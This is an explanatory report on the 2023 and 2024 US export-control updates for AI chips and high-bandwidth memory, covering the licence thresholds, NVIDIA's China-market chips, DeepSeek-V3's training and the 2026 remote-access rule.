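# The October 2023 and December 2024 updates to US AI chip and equipment controls

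## What the October 2022 controls covered and what they let through

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips, and the US government says it worries that China will use the same computing power for weapons design, military intelligence and surveillance. The October 2023 update changed the test for which chips need a licence and required licences for exports to many more countries. The December 2024 update added controls on high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor), more chipmaking equipment, and 140 more organisations.

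Both packages amended a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released on October 7 of that year. The Bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

### When an export needs a licence

Whether a shipment needs a licence under the EAR depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and for what purpose, and whether US law applies to it.

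BIS classifies items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The October 2022 rule created ECCN 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them, so the controls still apply when a chip is exported inside a server. Less powerful chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second fall under a new paragraph of ECCN 3A991. On its own, that classification requires a licence for exports to places like Iran and North Korea but not to China.

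The EAR group destination countries into lists. Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 cover countries of concern for national security, missile technology and US arms embargoes, respectively, and China is in D:5. Groups A:5 and A:6 cover friendly countries. The 2022 chip control, however, applied only to China and the few countries under anti-terrorism controls. It did not require a licence to send a 3A090 chip to a data centre in most other countries, a gap that BIS narrowed in October 2023.

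Licence requirements can depend on the recipient. BIS's Entity List names organisations that it believes act against US security or foreign policy interests. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury add names by majority vote and remove them only by unanimous vote. Harbin Institute of Technology and the chip designer Phytium are both on the list, so supplying them with anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, even for chips that an unlisted Chinese company can buy freely. Licence requirements can also depend on purpose. The 2022 rule covered specified items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet.

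Goods made in the United States are subject to the EAR, but the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. A foreign direct product rule treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if specified US technology or software produced it, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. If a European firm designs a chip that meets the 3A090 test, has it made in Taiwan on equipment of that kind, and sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the sale needs a US licence even if no American company is involved. The October 2022 rule created one foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers, and it extended a third to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

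Each control has a review policy that guides how BIS decides on licence applications. For most applications under the 2022 chip control, the policy was a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows good reason for approval.

The same rule covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment. It created ECCN 3B090 for specified tools, including machines that deposit metal and barrier layers on a wafer, and required a licence to send them to China. It also required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese plant making advanced logic or memory chips. The rule restricted Americans from supporting such plants, even with goods not otherwise subject to US law. Licence applications for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a friendly country got case-by-case review.

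### The two conditions in 3A090

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of two conditions.

The processing condition multiplied the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. This put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's arithmetic modes gave different products, the highest one counted. BIS used the rate the manufacturer claimed, but excluded the doubled figures advertised for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

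A chip met the interconnect condition if its total transfer rate, across all inputs and outputs in both directions, was 600 gigabytes per second or more. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count.

The interconnect bandwidth in that condition is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because a large AI model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an NVIDIA H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model therefore takes at least nine chips, and training it in a reasonable time takes far more. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, and each one sits idle until its inputs arrive. NVIDIA (2020) wrote in a server datasheet that spreading work over many processors "requires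 extremely fast movement of data".

NVIDIA's chips send and receive data over two kinds of connection. NVLink, which is NVIDIA's own, joins the chips inside one server. PCIe, a slower standard connection, joins each chip to the rest of the machine, including the network cards that connect to other servers. The 2022 test used the sum of the two speeds.

### How NVIDIA made the A800 and H800

The A100 was NVIDIA's main data-centre chip when BIS wrote the rule, and the H100 was its successor. NVIDIA (2021) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an NVLink speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a PCIe speed of 64. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity and about 990 trillion without it, with an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second and a PCIe speed of 128.

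Both chips needed a licence for China, so NVIDIA made a version of each for the Chinese market. According to Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which is 400 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's datasheet for a workstation model of the A800 gives the same speed. Lenovo also lists NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second for the H800, along with a large cut in 64-bit arithmetic performance.

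| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillions per second, not sparse) | Rate × 16 (threshold 4,800) | NVLink + PCIe, GB/s (threshold 600) | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 + 64 = 464 | No |
| H100 (SXM version) | 990 | about 15,800 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 (PCIe version) | 757 | about 12,100 | 400 + 128 = 528 | No |

The A100 exceeds the processing threshold by 4 per cent and the interconnect threshold by about a tenth, so BIS appears to have set both just below that chip's specifications. But 3A090 covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a chip that fell short of one was exempt from it however far it exceeded the other. The H800 in the table scores two and a half times the processing threshold, and NVIDIA could still sell it to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence.

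NVIDIA had good reason to slow NVLink rather than the processor. Cutting the A100's processing rate by 4 per cent would have worked just as well for that chip, but the H100 would have had to lose about 70 per cent of its processing power. A slower NVLink did not slow jobs that fit on one chip, or the network between servers, which does not run over NVLink.

Nvidia probably reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic because of the definition of a supercomputer, which has a threshold of 100 petaflops, since the reduction has no effect on the 3A090 result. At the H100's best 64-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second, about 1,500 chips reach that threshold. At the 0.8 trillion that Lenovo lists for the H800, it would take 125,000. AI customers lost little, because AI training mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

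### What NVIDIA sold

The A800 came out in November 2022, a month after the rule, according to Data Center Dynamics. The number of the two chips that NVIDIA shipped to China is not public, and the available figures are press reports of orders. In August 2023, Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) relayed the best-known figures, from the Financial Times. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed $5 billion in orders: $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and $4 billion for 2024. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the buyers were stockpiling because they feared Washington would ban the A800 as well. In *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023), NVIDIA said only that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order it many months ahead.

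The fears were justified in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the 3A090 test with one that covered both chips. Fortune (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that NVIDIA had by then filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and held more than $5 billion of orders for 2024, some of which it was trying to deliver early. The new rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but NVIDIA disclosed on October 24 that the government had applied it immediately to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips. The chips ordered for 2023 therefore probably arrived, and much of what was ordered for 2024 probably did not, though neither report establishes the quantities.

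### DeepSeek-V3

The clearest evidence of what the H800 could do is V3, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on 2,048 H800s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how much AI progress depends on computing power, gives the training time as 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days. The paper compares this with 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed about as well or worse.

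Most of the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours between V3 and Llama 405B comes from V3's design, so it does not prove that the slower link on V3's chips did not matter. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it consists of many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B. That tenfold difference in arithmetic is nearly as large as the difference in GPU-hours, and it would have reduced V3's GPU-hours on any chip.

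The engineers report that the slower link did cause problems. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across chips and depends heavily on NVLink. They fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. Each token in V3 goes to eight specialised experts, which could be on eight different servers, so they also changed the model to send each token to at most four servers. Data then crossed the network once per server and travelled the rest of the way over NVLink. Even so, up to 20 of each chip's processing units were moving data during training instead of calculating.

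*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from the case that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from building models near the frontier. That seems right, but it is a limited claim, and people have drawn stronger conclusions that the case does not support. DeepSeek could get H800s without evading the chip control because the October 2022 rule still allowed their sale. V3 is therefore good evidence that the interconnect condition was a poor way to keep training power out of China, but it is little help in judging the October 2023 thresholds, which ended those sales.

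The GPU-hour figure also doesn't show how little hardware a company needs to produce such a model. It covers V3's own training but not the earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues describe, on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. This is an outside estimate and could be well off. If it is even roughly right, the 2,048 chips were a small part of what DeepSeek could use.

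There is also some evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in saying so, and nobody has trained the same model on an unrestricted cluster for comparison, so the size of the handicap is unknown. V3 was trained on H800s and appeared more than a year after sales of those chips stopped. DeepSeek was free to keep using them because export controls block new shipments but don't affect hardware already in Chinese data centres.

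## October 2023: new chip thresholds and more countries

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition that had kept the A800 and H800 outside the 2022 controls. Processing power alone can now bring a chip under ECCN 3A090, and a less powerful chip is also covered if it has enough processing power for its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In reply to one public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the interconnect measure, but the new text of 3A090 contains no such condition.

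### Processing performance and density

The rule defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and running a neural network is mostly repeating that step. Datasheets count it as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. An exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip. The 2022 rules on multiple arithmetic modes and sparse figures still apply.

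The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 formula gave the same number. BIS rewrote the definition because companies had complained that the word "operation" had no agreed meaning.

The other measure is new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, is the total area of all logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors, whose current-carrying channel stands up from the surface instead of lying flat. Leading manufacturers have used these transistors for advanced chips since the 2010s. BIS excluded memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors, presumably because a designer could otherwise lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die to the package.

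### The two tiers

ECCN 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. ECCN 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. The ranges overlap, and a chip that meets both definitions belongs in the stricter tier, so the outcome for a data-centre chip is as follows:

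| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

BIS regards the upper tier as the most powerful data-centre chips, and the lower tier as chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems.

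BIS included density in the test because buyers can combine chips, and it wanted to stop them from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Suppose a company designs a chip of 200 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,700. Three of them would have a combined TPP of 5,100, slightly more than an A800, and use less silicon. If the only threshold were a TPP of 4,800 per chip, the company could sell thousands of them to China. But the chip's density is 8.5, so it falls under 3A090.a. To escape both tiers at the same TPP, it would have to be larger than 531 square millimetres, and each silicon wafer would then yield well under half as many chips.

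The density thresholds apply only above a minimum TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 1,500 falls outside them at any density. Four such chips have a combined TPP of 6,000, but using them together requires more boards, more power and more links between chips, and the links slow down training.

### How four NVIDIA chips score

The figures below come from NVIDIA's published performance specifications and the published sizes of its dies.

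| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H800 (PCIe version) | about 12,100 | 814 | 14.9 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but eligible for the notification exception |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | Not covered |

The A800 exceeds the density threshold of 5.92 by about 2 per cent, so BIS seems to have set that threshold to cover the A100 generation too.

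3A090 does not apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. BIS added this exclusion so that the new thresholds would not catch more and more consumer products as those got faster. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was already too fast to qualify, so the company released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is far above 5.92, but as a gaming card it needs no licence under 3A090. The exclusion depends on what the maker designed and marketed the chip for, and a customer can still put gaming cards in a server.

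For chips in between, the rule created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b and consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but not data-centre chips in 3A090.a. To ship to China under NAC, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the exporter may use the exception. If they refuse, the exporter can still apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial. NAC is not available for military users and does not override the Entity List.

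### More countries, and Chinese companies abroad

Under the 2022 rule, a company could send an H100 to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. The 2023 rule required a licence for every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except close partners that are also in A:5 or A:6. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, and Vietnam is in D:1. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to the same countries, so the requirement also applies to chips made in Taiwan.

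BIS said it extended the controls to more countries because chips were reaching China through third countries, and because Chinese companies were buying them through foreign subsidiaries or using data centres abroad. It did not want to stop ordinary sales to the added countries, so the review policies differ. Applications for China and the rest of D:5 face a presumption of denial. Applications for D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5 face a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case BIS presumes denial.

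The headquarters test also applies outside the listed countries. If a Chinese cloud company orders H100s for its own data centre in Germany, the exporter needs a licence, although a German company could buy the same chips without one. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad to train their models.

Chinese companies could still rent computing time on the restricted chips. The headquarters test applies to the company that receives the chips, so it would not be triggered if a Malaysian company bought them and sold computing time to a customer in Beijing. BIS knew of this problem in 2023 and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules, including a duty to verify their customers' identities. It did not adopt a licence requirement aimed at remote access until November 2026.

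### From the AI Diffusion Rule to November 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have replaced the country list with a worldwide tiered licensing system, and it added controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of some AI models. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during that period which parts remained valid.

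*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026, repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the 2023 licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

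The same rule restricts renting computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the control as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

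"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by current standards, but in about five months it could supply as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's training took. A Chinese developer could therefore train a similar model while staying under the threshold, but would struggle to train a much larger one.

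The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. On that reading, a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although splitting one training run between them would be slow and difficult. The control also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site displays. The firm thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal could be challenged.

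The November rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer falls under 3A090.a, and designers in the restricted countries now have fewer ways to overturn that presumption.

### The H20 and the memory objection

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which the lower tier would have covered it, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a lower TPP. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with much of the processing power disabled, and the disabled silicon still counts as area, which lowers the density. Since the rule no longer limited interconnect speed, NVIDIA could give the H20 an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800.

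The H20 also has more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster. NVIDIA lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100. Neither TPP nor density measures memory capacity or bandwidth, so critics argued that the thresholds missed the chip's main strength.

They had a good technical case. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. The H20 can read that much 57 times per second and the H100 48 times, so for a single user they could produce at most that many tokens per second, although the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

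The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. For the same model, the H20 reaches this limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster from about 44. At full load, the H100 could produce nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. These figures are theoretical ceilings that ignore the memory each conversation needs. Training and reading long prompts also depend mainly on arithmetic. The H20 is therefore strong at running models at low to moderate loads but weak at training them.

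BIS's answer is that it was aiming at training, and it introduced the thresholds under a heading about controlling chips "for AI training". By that standard they worked on the H20, because a developer needs between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. But BIS justified the rule by the harm China could do through both the "development and deployment" of AI models, and memory speed matters most in deployment. Training has also become more like deployment since 2023. Developers now train reasoning models partly by having them write out huge numbers of attempted solutions, which a chip with fast memory does well.

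The government adopted the critics' view in April 2025. NVIDIA disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying NVIDIA and did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

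The decision lasted three months, until NVIDIA announced in July that the government had assured it of licences. In August officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Officials argued that it was better for Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, as the industry had long maintained. Companies had told BIS after the 2022 rule that sales in China paid for research at home and that the controls benefited Chinese suppliers. BIS had replied that it was restricting items that China could not make, and that it would adjust if this changed. By the time the government issued the H20 licences, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

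### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This relaxation introduced memory speed into the chip rules. The H200 still needed a licence under the October 2023 thresholds, but exceeding them no longer meant that BIS would probably refuse one.

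NVIDIA had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had lobbied for the arrangement and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

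*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers had obtained US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips by July. That month, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China's own government was holding up imports. It began to let some through in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries.

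*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. If the 100,000 figure is right, one company's allowance had about 130 times the computing power at which the November rule requires a licence for remote access.

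On 17 November 2026, two days after BIS released that rule, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China. This put the future of the licensing arrangement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn its approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), so the company could in principle resume shipments. Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before. Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that he was chief executive again by 1 December, after 11 days away. It was unclear whether he would continue the halt.

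## December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory

The October 2023 thresholds applied to processors but not to the memory beside them. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still design its own AI chip and fit it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), released on 2 December, required a licence to send HBM to China. Companies had until 31 December to comply.

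### How HBM works, and why an AI processor needs it

Manufacturers build HBM from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory in computers. They grind the DRAM chips thin, stack four to twelve of them on a control chip, and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias. They then mount the stack next to the processor on a shared slab of silicon, which can hold far more wires than a circuit board.

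HBM is fast because it has many data wires. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024. At 6.4 billion bits per second per wire, the stack transfers 819 gigabytes per second (6.4 × 1,024 ÷ 8). A chip of GDDR6, a common graphics-card memory, can run each wire at 16 billion bits per second, but it has only 32 wires, so it transfers 64 gigabytes per second.

Without HBM, a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory per second, so it stays fully busy only if it does at least about 295 operations for each byte it reads. With twelve GDDR6 chips instead of HBM, it would need about 1,290. Training can often do many operations per byte, but generating text for a single user takes only about one, so switching to GDDR6 would make it more than four times slower.

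BIS also chose HBM because Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks, and BIS wrote that it wanted to slow China's attempts to make such chips itself. Few companies could supply HBM. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites market shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 per cent for Samsung and 18 per cent for Micron. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so BIS applied the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to HBM as well.

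### The density test

A new paragraph, ECCN 3A090.c, covers memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2, where

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Both figures are for the whole stack, or for the package if the stack is inside one. The control covers any DRAM that exceeds the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The table uses manufacturers' bandwidth figures and typical published dimensions, which vary slightly between suppliers.

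| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Not covered |
| HBM2, original speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Covered, may qualify for the licence exception |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | Covered, just above the exception's ceiling |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Covered |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Covered |

BIS used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. If the limit were 500 gigabytes per second per stack, a manufacturer could halve the area and bandwidth of an HBM3 stack and sell the customer two, each with a bandwidth of about 410 gigabytes per second, for the same total bandwidth. The density of each smaller stack would still be 7.4. BIS had added performance density to the processor rules for much the same reason.

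Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other Country Group D:5 country, or to a company headquartered in one of those places, wherever it takes delivery. BIS applies a presumption of denial to those companies, but a presumption of approval if the recipient in China belongs to a company headquartered elsewhere. The HBM controls cover fewer countries than the processor controls. For example, a Vietnamese company in Vietnam can generally buy HBM without a licence.

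The control covers only HBM that has not been packaged with a processor. Once the two are packaged together, the exporter classifies the combined product under the October 2023 processor thresholds. BIS considered those rules sufficient because it was concerned about separate HBM stacks that Chinese companies could build into their own AI chips. BIS also specified that HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM, so that exporters cannot avoid 3A090.c by adding such a chip.

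### License Exception HBM

The rule also created License Exception HBM, which allows licence-free exports of some older stacks to China for packaging. A stack qualifies if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. On the figures above, HBM2 at its original speed qualifies, but the faster version exceeds the limit by about 1 per cent. An HBM2E stack with a bandwidth of 460 gigabytes per second would need an area of more than 139 square millimetres to qualify, so in practice the exception excludes HBM2E and newer generations.

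The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a Group A:5 country and cannot have an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the site that will package it with the chip. Distributors cannot take part, and the only permitted intermediaries are freight and customs agents hired by the packaging site. The site cannot be in a Chinese plant that makes advanced-node chips.

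A packaging site whose owner is headquartered in the United States or a friendly country can send the finished chips directly to the designer, and must confirm in writing that it has done so. Any other site must return the chips to the HBM exporter, which counts the HBM units inside and checks the total against the number it sent before forwarding the chips to the designer.

If the two numbers differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter cannot forward the returned chips, or send more HBM to that designer or packaging site, until it has explained the difference. For example, if it sent 10,000 stacks and the returned chips contain 9,880, the gap is 1.2 per cent. If it cannot explain the gap, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. BIS expected about ten such notifications a year.

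The finished chip must also fall below the 3A090 processor thresholds. The exception can therefore be used for products such as networking chips, but not for a Chinese rival to the H100. The only way around this condition was a temporary general licence for packaging sites owned by American or allied companies.

### The temporary licence

That licence let companies keep using factories in China to make products containing HBM. If the product was an advanced AI chip, its final user had to be outside the restricted countries and could not be a Chinese company. Other products, such as consumer electronics, could go to any destination, subject to the usual rules.

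BIS set the HBM part of the licence to run until 31 December 2026. There is no sign that BIS has extended that date, and the text seems to have dropped out of the regulations a year early. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists two October 2023 amendments to the relevant part of the EAR as expiring on 1 January 2026. In BIS's *General Prohibitions*, as of 15 April 2026, the paragraph that once held the licence contains only the word "Reserved". The December 2024 rule probably changed the licence's end date without changing the expiry date of the paragraph around it.

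Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the agency's rules, also mentions no extension or replacement. An exporter that wants to rely on the licence in its last weeks would be wise to ask BIS whether it is still in effect.

### A new definition of advanced DRAM

Restricting China's imports of HBM would achieve less if Chinese plants could freely buy the equipment to make HBM themselves. The 2022 controls on supplying advanced Chinese chip plants covered plants making DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern.

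A manufacturer could greatly improve its memory without making the lines finer, either by arranging the cells (the circuits that each store one bit) more compactly or by stacking the chips. HBM uses stacking, which the old definition did not capture. In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch test with two others. A DRAM chip counts as advanced if it has a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, density is total capacity divided by footprint, so eight layers that each hold 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre have a combined density of 0.8.

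BIS said it did not intend to change which plants the control currently affected, but its numbers were wrong for that purpose. It took them from an industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre DRAM. The cell-area limit of about 0.0019 square micrometres matches a standard formula, six times the square of the half-pitch (6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres). Real chips of that class had larger cells, so a plant making cells of 0.0022 square micrometres could escape the new definition even though BIS meant to cover it.

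Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It added a third test, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per chip, aimed at DRAM made for stacking. It also corrected the unit in a note on measuring density from gigabytes to gigabits, which are eight times smaller. The bureau acknowledged that the revision covered DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. It did not name them, but the most likely candidates are plants belonging to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker.

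### Stockpiles and HBM inside other products

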